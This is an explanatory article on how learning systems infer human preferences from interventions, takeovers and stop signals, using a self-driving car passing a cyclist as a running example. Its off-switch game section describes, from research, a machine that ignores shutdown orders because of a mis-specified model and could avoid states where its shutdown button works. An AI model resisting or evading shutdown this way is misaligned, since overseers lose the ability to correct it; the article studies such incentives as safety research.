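# Human interventions, takeovers and stop signals as evidence of preference

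## What an intervention is and what a learner records

Many machines have a supervisor, a person who can halt them, take over the controls or redirect them. Each such act is an intervention. Supervisors mostly intervene when they dislike what a machine is doing or seems about to do, so interventions carry information about what they want. Researchers use records of interventions to train robots, driving systems and language-model assistants. The information is indirect, because a supervisor who hits the brake has not stated a goal or graded the machine's performance. The learning system has to infer a preference from the act, its timing and the sensor readings around it.

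Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The car is doing 40 km/h and the cyclist 18, and the car's planned path would pass the cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare. The car is 12 metres back, so the supervisor in the driver's seat has about two seconds to brake or let it carry on.

The *state* is the situation at one instant, including where the car and the cyclist are, how fast each is moving, and how wide the road is. An *action* is what the car does next, here a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The car's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* gives a trajectory a numerical score meant to represent how well it matches what the person wants. The score is usually a sum of the rewards at each step, r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂)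 + …, where s is a state, a an action, and γ a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Reward and action value can differ, as they do in the cyclist case. Holding speed for the next fifth of a second may earn a good immediate reward, since the car makes progress and hits nobody. Its action value may still be poor, because two seconds later the car will be alongside a cyclist who could wobble. A supervisor who brakes early is presumably responding to something like the action value.

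### What each kind of intervention leaves in the log

The learner gets a log, not the reward function, which exists, if anywhere, in the supervisor's head. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) use a compact log in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Every 0.2 seconds, their system stores the state, the machine's action, the human's action (blank if there was none), whether the human intervened, and the next state. Here is one row of such a log for each of four things the supervisor might do about the cyclist.

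| Supervisor | State | Machine's action | Human's action | Intervened | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 12 m behind | Hold speed, pass at 80 cm | Blank | No | 11 m behind, same speed |
| Presses a stop button | 12 m behind | Hold speed, pass at 80 cm | Blank | Yes | Car halts, run ends |
| Takes over and brakes | 12 m behind | Hold speed, pass at 80 cm | Brake, stay in lane | Yes | 11 m behind, slowing |
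| Redirects: "more room" | 12 m behind | Hold speed, pass at 80 cm | A direction of change | Yes | 11 m behind, moving out |

A *stop signal* only halts the machine. Its row looks like the row for doing nothing, except for the flag and the abrupt end. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study emergency stops and point out that a stop marks behaviour that should not continue but does not specify what to do instead. The supervisor might have wanted the car to wait behind the cyclist, swing wide, or take another street, and the row would be the same in all three cases.

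In a *takeover*, the supervisor controls the machine for a time, and the log records the human's action at each step. Peng and colleagues have the policy keep proposing actions during the takeover, and they store each proposal alongside the human's action. The learner then has two actions for the same state, but only the human's was carried out, so the outcome of the machine's is unknown.

*Redirection* changes the machine's course but leaves it in control. The closest equivalent in robotics is the "relative correction" described in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022). The teacher indicates which way an action should change, but not what the right action would be. In COACH, one of the methods surveyed there, the person signals only "increase" or "decrease", and a preset constant fixes the size of the change. Another method offers a menu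 of advice, in which "accelerate" might multiply the current speed by 1.1. The five-part record fits redirection less neatly, because the human's field holds a hint rather than a complete action. The person may have to give several hints before the machine reaches the action they had in mind.

Logs from real cars are larger and less tidy. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, work with production vehicles that save the thirty seconds before and after each takeover, including the sensor data, the model's planned path and the driver's correction. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected twenty-second clips that combine road video, vehicle motion, pedal and steering inputs, and the status of the assistance system. They warn that the logged moment of takeover may not be the moment the driver acted.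 A driver can start to press the pedal while the system is still engaged, and the system may switch off only afterwards. In such cases, labelling the driving by the system's status attributes to the machine a short stretch in which the driver was already pressing the pedal.

### Two ways to learn, and why demonstrations run out

Imitation learning trains a policy from a teacher's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as a prediction problem. For driving, this means recording the states good drivers encounter and the actions they take, then fitting a policy that gives those actions high probability in those states. Inverse reinforcement learning is less direct. It estimates a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that scores well on it.

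Reinforcement learning starts from the reward instead. The machine tries actions, receives a reward after each, and shifts its policy towards actions with higher estimated value, so it can find behaviour that no teacher showed it. But somebody has to write the reward function, and Peng and colleagues list several problems with this approach: a hand-made reward is hard to tune for a complex task, the machine may find a loophole in it, and a machine learning by trial and error on a real street will make mistakes there. Interventions are of interest to both approaches because a takeover contains a short demonstration, and a designer can turn the fact that somebody intervened into a penalty.

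Cloning lets small errors compound, which explains much of the interest in interventions. Suppose the demonstrations come from careful drivers who all leave a cyclist a metre and a half of room. A policy fitted to them will be slightly off somewhere, and the car drifts twenty centimetres closer than any of them would have. Few or no demonstrations cover that state, so the policy's next action is less reliable, and the one after that even less so. The general term for this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a learner meets is distribution shift (Celemin and colleagues use the narrower term covariate shift).

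*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the problem. If a task lasts T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in states the teacher visits, then its total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, and all the steps after that mistake may go wrong, since nothing in the data covers them. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one error in ten thousand, isolated mistakes would add 0.06 to the total loss on average, while the bound allows for 36.

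Their answer was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and the idea is to collect the teacher's advice in the states the learner itself gets into:

1. The teacher drives, and a first policy learns to imitate the result.
2. The current policy drives. In early rounds the teacher's action may replace the policy's at some randomly chosen steps, to keep the car out of absurd situations.
3. For every state visited, the teacher supplies the action he or she would have taken there.
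4. These pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the designer keeps whichever policy does best on validation.

If the car tends to drift towards cyclists, the second round contains states in which it has drifted, each paired with the teacher's correction. This improves the guarantee. The extra cost is now at most uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher drives from then on. If a good driver could recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if a mistake is beyond repair, as it may be eighty centimetres from a cyclist, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

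In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that DAgger requires a human teacher to provide labels in states a decent driver would never enter. They also object that the teacher's suggestions do not move the car, so the teacher steers without feeling the result, responds late and then over-corrects. It is far more natural to let the supervisor decide when to take the controls, as a variant called HG-DAgger does. Driving researchers still build on DAgger, and *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gathers its data around takeovers instead of at every step.

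That convenience makes the data harder to interpret. In DAgger, the teacher fills in the human's column in every row with the action they would take there. In an intervention log, that column may be blank in most rows. The rest are filled because somebody decided to act, and the learner has to infer what that decision meant.

### What the same event can mean

One reading of the takeover row in the table is that **the machine's action was bad**, meaning that its value, Q(s, machine's action), fell below what the supervisor would accept. Peng and colleagues read it this way when they train their value estimate towards a negative number for every interrupted action. It is hard to say which action was bad, though. The car's plan to pass at 80 centimetres was probably in place well before the supervisor's foot moved, so Spencer and colleagues mark the whole last part of the machine's trajectory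 as bad, with a setting for how far back to go. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), which adopts their scheme, starts the bad stretch shortly before the takeover and ends it shortly before the person hands control back, so it includes some of the human's own driving. This can make sense, because a person can do the right thing in a place where the car should never have been.

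A learner can also conclude that **the human's action was good**, meaning that Q(s, human's action) is at or near the highest available in that state. Plain imitation depends on this conclusion, and Peng and colleagues assume it too. It can be false even when the first conclusion is true, and vice versa. *RLIF* (2023) models a supervisor who judges the machine by one standard and acts by another, so a person may be right that a robot is handling a task badly and still be unable to do it any better. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the supervisor into a gate, which determines when to intervene, and a corrective policy, which determines what to do with the controls. Timing can also make this conclusion misleading. Ren and colleagues note that a necessary correction may begin only after the trouble has started. A driver who brakes hard four metres from the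 cyclist has done well in the circumstances, but a car that imitated the driver would learn to brake too late.

A more cautious learner may infer only that **the human's action was better than the machine's**, or Q(s, human's action) > Q(s, machine's action), without inferring how good either action was. Braking late is better than hitting the cyclist, even if both are poor driving. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses comparisons of this sort. Its log flags each step at which an intervention began, and the method turns these flags into preferences between pairs of trajectory segments. Comparisons suit people who can tell better from worse but are not expert drivers. A stop is harder to treat this way because the only alternative it offers is standing still, though one can model it as a choice between continuing and halting and assign that choice a probability.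 Another difficulty is that one side of the comparison usually never happened. The car did not pass at 80 centimetres, so the log contains at most its plan to do so.

An intervention can also happen when **nothing in particular was wrong**. The supervisor may have braked because the turning for home was just ahead, not because of the cyclist. Wang and Zhou found that drivers also switch assistance off to turn, change lanes or stop at an intersection. This happened often enough that they checked video and signals by hand to exclude such events from their analysis. Ren and colleagues add cases where the driver takes over even though the car's plan was reasonable. In these cases the row supports no conclusion about either action value, and a learner that penalises the machine anyway will overtake less in places where overtaking was fine.

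The recorded row is the same in all four cases, so a designer who picks a reading adds an assumption about the supervisor. Stronger assumptions can be wrong in more ways. If the human's action was the best available, it was at least as good as the machine's, so the second reading implies most of the third, but the third implies neither the second nor the first.

### Rows in which nobody intervened

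The same question arises for rows in which the supervisor does nothing. Celemin and colleagues describe HG-DAgger as training on the human's portions of the drive, which leaves these rows out. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that this wastes a signal, because a decision to leave the machine alone also gives information about how good the state and action are. Spencer and colleagues make the signal explicit by assuming that the supervisor has in mind a region of "good enough" behaviour, leaves the machine alone inside it, and takes over as soon as the machine goes outside it. Under that assumption, a row with no intervention means that the action was acceptable, but not that the supervisor would have done the same. For example, a supervisor who would have driven at 40 km/h may never correct a car that holds 35.

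"As soon as" is a strong assumption about a person watching a road. The supervisor may have been looking at the mirror, or may have seen the cyclist and needed another second. The action at fault may also have come earlier, because some actions draw no intervention themselves but lead to states where one is unavoidable, as Pronovost and colleagues state formally. If the car committed to the narrow gap three seconds earlier, while the supervisor saw no reason to act, the row for that moment has "No" under "Intervened".

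To interpret a missing intervention, a learner would need to know the gate, the supervisor's rule for when to intervene, but the log doesn't record it. For example, two supervisors might be in identical cars, one who brakes whenever a pass will leave less than 1.5 metres and one who tolerates anything over half a metre. If both cars start to pass a cyclist at 80 centimetres, the log will show an intervention ("Yes") for the first supervisor and none ("No") for the second, even though the state and action are the same.

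## Reading a stop as a choice between two courses

A learning algorithm that lacks the rule a supervisor uses to decide when to intervene can assume one. The simplest assumption is that a supervisor with a stop button compares what would happen if the machine continued with what would happen if it halted, and usually picks the better option. Each press is then evidence that the supervisor preferred halting, and each decision not to press is evidence that they preferred letting the machine continue. The idea grew out of a small game-theoretic model of when a machine should let a person switch it off.

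### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with one machine, one person and one proposed action. The machine moves first. It can act without giving the person a chance to object, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine's goal is to do as well as possible by the person.

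In the cyclist case, suppose the car cannot tell whether its supervisor values clearance, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Passing at 80 centimetres is worth −4 to a supervisor who values clearance and +1 to one who doesn't. Stopping is worth −1 to either of them, because it wastes time. Measured from the stop, the pass is therefore worth −3 or +2, and those are the two possible values of U. The car's options come out as follows:

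- Passing at once is worth ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −0.5 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, because a rational supervisor stops the bad pass and allows the good one.

In general, the machine can get max(E[U], 0) by deciding alone and E[max(U, 0)] by waiting. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse in expectation, and it is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information before a decision never lowers its expected value. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, because it would learn nothing from the supervisor's answer.

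A press reveals the sign of U. In the example, that is enough to identify the correct hypothesis, because only one of the two makes U negative. With more hypotheses, every one that makes U negative would remain possible, and a supervisor who mildly dislikes the pass would press the same switch as one who is horrified by it. The argument also holds only if the press depends on U. If the switch tripped at random, for example because of lightning, waiting would lead to a mixture of acting and switching off, and the machine could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

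### Supervisors who make mistakes

Real supervisors' judgement falls somewhere between perfect and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly reliable at judging what it should do and the child is not.

They model a fallible person as one who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability of letting the action proceed is 1/(1 + exp(−U/b)), where b is the amount of noise. With b = 1, the cyclist's supervisor allows a good pass 88% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, and the value of waiting falls from 1 to about 0.81. For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the gain from waiting:

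gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second is the machine's expected loss if the overrides came at random. In the toddler's case, σ² is small and π′ is close to zero, so the second term outweighs the first.

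A designer could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this reduces the value the machine delivers, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions about normal distributions and the shape of human error. It shows that the machine's best move depends on five quantities: the probability that U is positive, its average size when positive and when negative, and how often the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. The last two matter separately because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. In the cyclist case, allowing a bad pass loses 3, while blocking a good one forgoes 2. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time in both cases, waiting has an expected value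 of 0, and below that accuracy the car would do better to stop without asking.

A supervisor may also make mistakes because they can't see everything. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine each observe only part of the situation. A rational machine can always defer to a rational person who sees everything, and it never needs to defer when it sees everything. Between those extremes, the incentive to defer doesn't change steadily, and giving the person more information can make the machine less willing to defer.

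A machine that discounts its supervisor's judgement should also learn less from being stopped. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) find in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers the preference behind an order can always do better than one that follows it literally. The advantage shrinks when the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational the person is, and they suggest erring towards obedience.

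*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of the harm a wrong model can do. A machine does not know a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and considers an action worth 2 − 52θ to the person. In one case in ten, a programming error flips the sign, so the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead. The action then looks good for either value of θ, so an order to stop cannot change the machine's assessment, whatever the order reveals about θ. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, the person loses 50. Since the person can never gain more than 2, their expected result is negative under any strategy. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order makes a positive expected result possible again, unless the machine can avoid the states in which the shutdown button works.

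Obeying a stop and learning from it are therefore separate matters. A machine hard-coded to stop will halt regardless of what it believes about the person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and the machine's incentive to allow oversight comes from the rewards it has learned, even if it isn't uncertain about the person's rewards. The original game ends after a single decision, and the switch is the machine's only source of information about U, so the game doesn't address how a machine should use a press afterwards.

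### From a press to a reward function

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to spoken instructions, as choices that are approximately rational for the reward function the person has in mind. To interpret a piece of behaviour, such as pressing a stop button, the learner needs to know what options the person had and what each option meant for the machine's trajectory.

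1. **List the options.** The *choice set* contains two things the supervisor could do, {off, do nothing}.
2. **Turn each option into a trajectory.** "Off" stands for everything the machine did up to the moment of the press, followed by staying where it is for the rest of the period. "Do nothing" stands for the trajectory the machine was going to carry out. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping the grounding.
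3. **Give each option a probability.** The supervisor is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. For a candidate reward function r,

   P(off | r) = exp(β·r(halt)) / [exp(β·r(halt)) + exp(β·r(continue))]

   where "halt" and "continue" are the two trajectories from step 2.
4. **Update.** By Bayes' rule,

   P(r | off) = P(off | r) × P(r) / P(off)

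   where P(r) is the probability of r before the press, and P(off) is the sum of P(off | r) × P(r) over all the candidates.

β measures how reliably the supervisor picks the better option. When β is 0, the supervisor is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, the supervisor almost never picks the worse one. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the reward from driving the car has already done cancels out. If halting is worth 0, the formula gives the same curve as the noisy supervisor in the off-switch game, with β = 1/b. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it assumes as little as possible beyond the premise that a person falls short of the best option by a certain amount on average.

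For the cyclist, with β = 1, the numbers are these.

| Hypothesis | Reward for halting | Reward for passing | Chance of a stop | Probability before | After a stop | After no stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values clearance | −1 | −4 | 95% | 50% | 89% | 5% |
| Does not | −1 | +1 | 12% | 50% | 11% | 95% |

The 89% is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119). If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the learner uses the probabilities of no stop instead, and 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.881) gives 5%. A second stop in the same circumstances would raise the 89% to about 98%, provided the two decisions are independent given the supervisor's preferences.

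Here, the absence of a stop is stronger evidence than a stop. A supervisor with no interest in clearance still stops the car 12% of the time, while one who values clearance lets the pass happen only 5% of the time. But this depends on the supervisor watching. If the supervisor looked away three times in ten, the probability that they value clearance would be about 27% after no stop and still 89% after a stop.

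The result also depends on β. One stop raises the probability of "values clearance" to only 62% at β = 0.2, but to 99.8% at β = 3. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show why guessing too high is riskier than guessing too low. If the person chooses badly, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a supervisor who doesn't care about clearance braked by mistake, the model would give the true hypothesis a probability of 38% at β = 0.2, but only 0.2% at β = 3. In their simulations, which included stops, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. They recommend estimating β from a calibration session in which the person pursues a known goal. Their study with real people had only seven participants and covered demonstrations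 and comparisons, so it didn't measure β for stops.

### The course that nobody saw

The formula compares halting with the car's planned trajectory, but a supervisor who stops the car has compared halting with what they expected the car to do. The supervisor can't see the plan, and may have expected the car to pass the cyclist at 20 centimetres or hit them. Suppose that expected outcome is worth −4 to both kinds of supervisor, regardless of their views on clearance. Both then stop the car 95% of the time, so the press should leave the learner's estimate at 50%. A learner that puts the planned 80 centimetres into the formula will instead move to 89%. The opposite error occurs when the supervisor does nothing because they expect the car to move out, but it stays on its course.

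The off-switch game avoids this problem by having the machine announce its action. Ghosal and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the person sees the planned trajectory. They also define the choice differently, letting the person pick any moment along the plan to stop and end the episode. A supervisor who stops the car at 12 metres has therefore also declined to stop it at 20 or at 6. We can infer more about the supervisor's preferences from one press this way, but only by assuming that the supervisor weighed all those moments.

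Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the learner is wrong about the person's options. Their example is a shopper who doesn't notice the cheaper packet of peanuts and so buys an expensive, flashy one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a liking for flashy packaging. Freedman and colleagues tested the problem with simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds containing lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided lava but never reached the goal, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. Some kinds of error cancelled out on average. The worst kind occurred when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person, which could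 lead it to infer the opposite of the true preference. The tests used demonstrations, but Jeon and colleagues apply the same inference formula to stops.

Even if the forecast is correct and the supervisor is perfectly rational, a stop shows only that r(halt) ≥ r(continue). It doesn't show how the car's other courses rank, or that halting was good, since in the example halting is worth −1.

A learner may still draw conclusions about courses other than the two being compared, but those conclusions depend on its list of hypotheses. Suppose a supervisor stops a car from overtaking a cyclist. If the hypothesis "values clearance" implies that a wide pass is fine, the stop makes the learner more confident about passing wide. But the supervisor may dislike overtaking cyclists on this road at any distance. If the list leaves out that possibility, the stop still makes "values clearance" more probable,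 and the car passes wide next time.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, describe the limitation geometrically. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the goal or contact with lava, and examine how many sets of weights remain possible after different kinds of feedback. Each stop rules out only the sets that violate a single inequality, which can involve only features found along the halted trajectory. If the car never entered the oncoming lane, the learner cannot tell from the stop alone what the supervisor thinks of that lane. With five pieces of feedback each, stops left more possibilities open than demonstrations, corrections or comparisons between trajectories. The same was true when the number of stops was unlimited.

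Stops did better than this ranking suggests in one test, a grid world where lava was the main danger and feedback was drawn at random. There, rewards learned from stops performed better than rewards learned from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the machine entered lava, while the two randomly chosen trajectories in a comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it. So stops may be a good way to learn about a few serious hazards but a poor way to learn about everything else. The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward function, so the experiments didn't test the effect of human error.

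A takeover reveals more than a stop because the supervisor also shows an alternative. How much more it reveals depends on the choice set, meaning the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. Jeon and colleagues describe two models of correction. In one, the choice set holds every push the person could have given a robot arm. The learner smooths the chosen push into a complete new trajectory and infers that this trajectory is probably about as good as any the person could have produced. In the other model, which they call improvement, the set holds only the machine's trajectory and the person's, so the learner infers that the person's is probably better.

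If the supervisor takes over and brakes behind the cyclist, this is evidence under the first model that braking is better than swinging wide. But the supervisor may never have considered swinging wide, or may have lacked the time or skill to do it safely. The improvement model does not include this comparison, and is safer to use when nobody knows which options the supervisor had in mind.

### When stopping is dangerous or costs effort

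Stopping does little harm in the worked example, but on a motorway it could cause a crash. Suppose a car there is about to pass a motorcyclist closely, with the same values for the pass as before, but stopping in the lane is now worth −6 to everyone. Even a supervisor who values clearance will usually let this pass happen, because stopping is worse. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the probability that they value clearance should therefore fall only from 50% to about 47%. A learner that still values the stop at −1 would lower it to 5%, mistaking the supervisor's caution about stopping for approval of close passes.

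Jeon and colleagues' grounding can represent the danger of stopping on a motorway, because "off" includes staying put for the rest of the period and the reward function can penalise a stationary car there. Ghosal and colleagues' model ends the episode at the stop, so what happens to the car afterwards does not affect the score.

Intervening also takes effort, since the supervisor has to reach for the button and then get the car moving again. Jeon and colleagues note that people may weigh their own effort against the reward they want the machine to pursue, although the paper's basic formula leaves effort out. If that effort counts as a loss of 1 for the cyclist's supervisor, the figure after a stop rises from 89% to 95%, and the figure after no stop rises from 5% to 11%. Effort makes an intervention stronger evidence of a preference and a non-intervention weaker evidence, because the supervisor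 may have disliked the pass but not enough to intervene.

### Choosing to stop when steering was possible

Many supervisors can both stop the machine and correct it. Jeon and colleagues argue that choosing to stop it rather than correct it is also evidence of the supervisor's preferences. They call this choice between types of feedback *meta-choice*, and it comes before the choice of a particular stop or correction.

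The model splits the decision into two stages. The supervisor first chooses a type of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀ × expected reward of that type), where β₀ measures how well the supervisor chooses between types. The supervisor then chooses an option within that type, using the Boltzmann formula as before. The probability of a particular stop is the probability of choosing to stop, multiplied by the probability of then pressing "off" instead of doing nothing. For a given β₀, a stop is less likely under reward functions that make a correction look attractive, so observing a stop is evidence against those reward functions.

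Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who could correct or stop a machine crossing a grid towards a goal. In one layout every available correction led through lava, so the best response was to stop the machine. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than a learner that considered the stop alone. In another layout the best response was a correction, and the learner inferred that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not pressed "off". The learner that used meta-choice made better decisions in new layouts, and its advantage grew with β₀.

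In the cyclist example, a stop when the oncoming lane was clear suggests that the supervisor did not want the car to pass wide either. The plain two-option model gave no information about the wide pass, and this reading adds some. But it assumes that the supervisor considered steering and rejected it, when the stop button may just have been easier to reach.

In the simulations, when the person chose between types of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was meaningful formed badly distorted beliefs and made worse decisions. When the person chose with at least moderate care, an inaccurate estimate of β₀ did much less harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between types of feedback. They also limit it to behaviour that people use deliberately to communicate with the machine, which may exclude a driver who brakes in alarm.

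## What is missing when people choose where to step in

The Boltzmann formula is used to interpret one decision at a time, but a learner usually trains on a log of many thousands of moments, only a few of which contain a correction. Because a supervisor chose when to step in, those few are not a random sample of the machine's behaviour, and a learner that treats them as one will wrongly estimate where the machine fails. This error is called selection bias, and most of the theory about it comes from surveys, labour economics, courts and medicine.

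### What opens the gate

A supervisor has to notice a fault before correcting it, and some faults are much easier to notice than others. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, recording about 200,000 steps. They used a separately trained value function to compare the robot's action at each step with the best one available. By that measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but takeovers tended to come after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had got worse. The study was small, but it suggests that people step in when a robot is visibly stuck and may not correct a poor action while it is progressing quickly.

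Whether people step in also depends on what is at stake and how far they trust the machine. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had people clear a table together with a robot arm. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick the object up instead. The team scored 3 if the robot moved a wine glass safely, −9 if it broke the glass, and 0 if the person stepped in. Someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability p should let it try only if 3p − 9(1 − p) is above 0, which means p must be above 75%. For a can of fish, worth 2 or −4, the threshold is 67%. Dropping a sealed water bottle loses no points, so there is no reason to step in. A person who gives the robot a 70% chance with every object would let it move the bottles and the can but would take the glass themselves.

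In one study, the robot could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass. A learner that treated those stops as evidence of error would conclude that the robot was bad at moving glasses.

Other faults are missing from the log because intervening takes effort. A supervisor with both hands on the wheel may correct a slight drift that a supervisor at a remote console would leave alone. More faults are missing because of delays and lapses of attention.

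### Blanks that have a cause

Every row of an intervention log is missing either what the supervisor would have done, if nobody stepped in, or what the machine's action would have led to, if somebody did. How harmful these gaps are depends on what caused them.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. His theory distinguishes three situations, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost readings are *missing completely at random*. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface it stood on, the readings are *missing at random*, because failures are random within each type of surface. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the readings are *missing not at random*, because the chance of losing a reading depends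 on the object's weight.

Supervisors step in when a car's pass looks bad to them, so whether an intervention log contains a judgement depends on what the judgement is. A scale that fails with heavy objects has the same problem, because whether it gives a reading depends on the weight. If the car instead asked its supervisor to judge every tenth pass in town and every fiftieth on the motorway, the missing judgements would be missing at random, and an analyst who knew which road each pass was on could allow for the difference.

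Rubin adds another condition for Bayesian inference, which the previous section used to interpret stops. The process that causes the missing values must be unrelated to the quantity the analyst is estimating. That condition fails here because a supervisor who values clearance will both intervene at more of the close passes and steer wider when correcting them. A learner that ignores when the supervisor chooses to intervene therefore loses evidence about that preference.

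In *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, Heckman (1979) treats selection bias as an omitted-variable problem. Suppose a learner is trained to predict how hard a supervisor would brake from the width of the gap when a car passes a cyclist, using only the passes on which the supervisor took over. Supervisors often take over on close passes, but on wide ones they do so only when something else is wrong, such as a wobble by the cyclist that the log doesn't record. The wide passes in the log therefore include an unusual number of hard stops. Because the learner omits how likely each pass was to lead to a takeover, it underestimates how much the gap matters.

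In Heckman's two-stage method, the analyst first uses all the passes to estimate how likely a supervisor is to step in, then adds a term based on that likelihood to the equation for braking. Heckman applied his techniques to women's labour supply, where the data have a similar gap because wages are recorded only for women with jobs. The correction relies on assumptions about the unrecorded influences. It is more dependable if the analyst can find something that affects whether supervisors step in but not how hard they should brake, such as how far their hands were from the wheel, though a log may not include this kind of information.

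Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. A takeover resembles a decision to detain, because the supervisor prevents the event that would have shown whether the worry was justified.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained only on the outcomes that human decisions left visible does not learn the probability its designers want. The designers want P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the recorded features X. The model learns P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the human decision left the outcome visible. A car's designers would get the rate of bad outcomes among passes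 that supervisors did not interrupt, which is probably lower than the rate the car would have without a supervisor.

### Town passes and motorway passes

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A car makes 1,000 passes in town and 1,000 on motorways, and gets 10% wrong in each place. In town, supervisors catch 80% of the errors and also take over on 5% of the passes the car gets right. On motorways, they catch only 20% of the errors and never take over needlessly.

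| | Town | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Takeovers on errors | 80 | 20 |
| Takeovers on sound passes | 45 | 0 |
| Raw takeover rate | 12.5% | 2% |
| Errors among passes left alone | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 80 of 980 (8.2%) |

Takeovers make the car look six times worse in town, although its true error rate is the same on both roads. A learner that imitates corrections would get four times as many corrected errors from town as from the motorway. If it also treated every pass without a takeover as approved, it would accept 80 errors on the motorway and 20 in town as good driving. More driving would only make the learner more confident in the false comparison, because the raw takeover rates would still be close to 12.5% and 2% after ten million passes of each kind.

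The rates can be corrected if the analyst knows how supervisors behave. Let e be the true error rate, c the catch rate (the share of errors that draw a takeover) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of sound passes that do). Then

raw rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (raw rate − f) / (c − f)

For town this is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. For motorways it is (2 − 0) / (20 − 0), also 10%.

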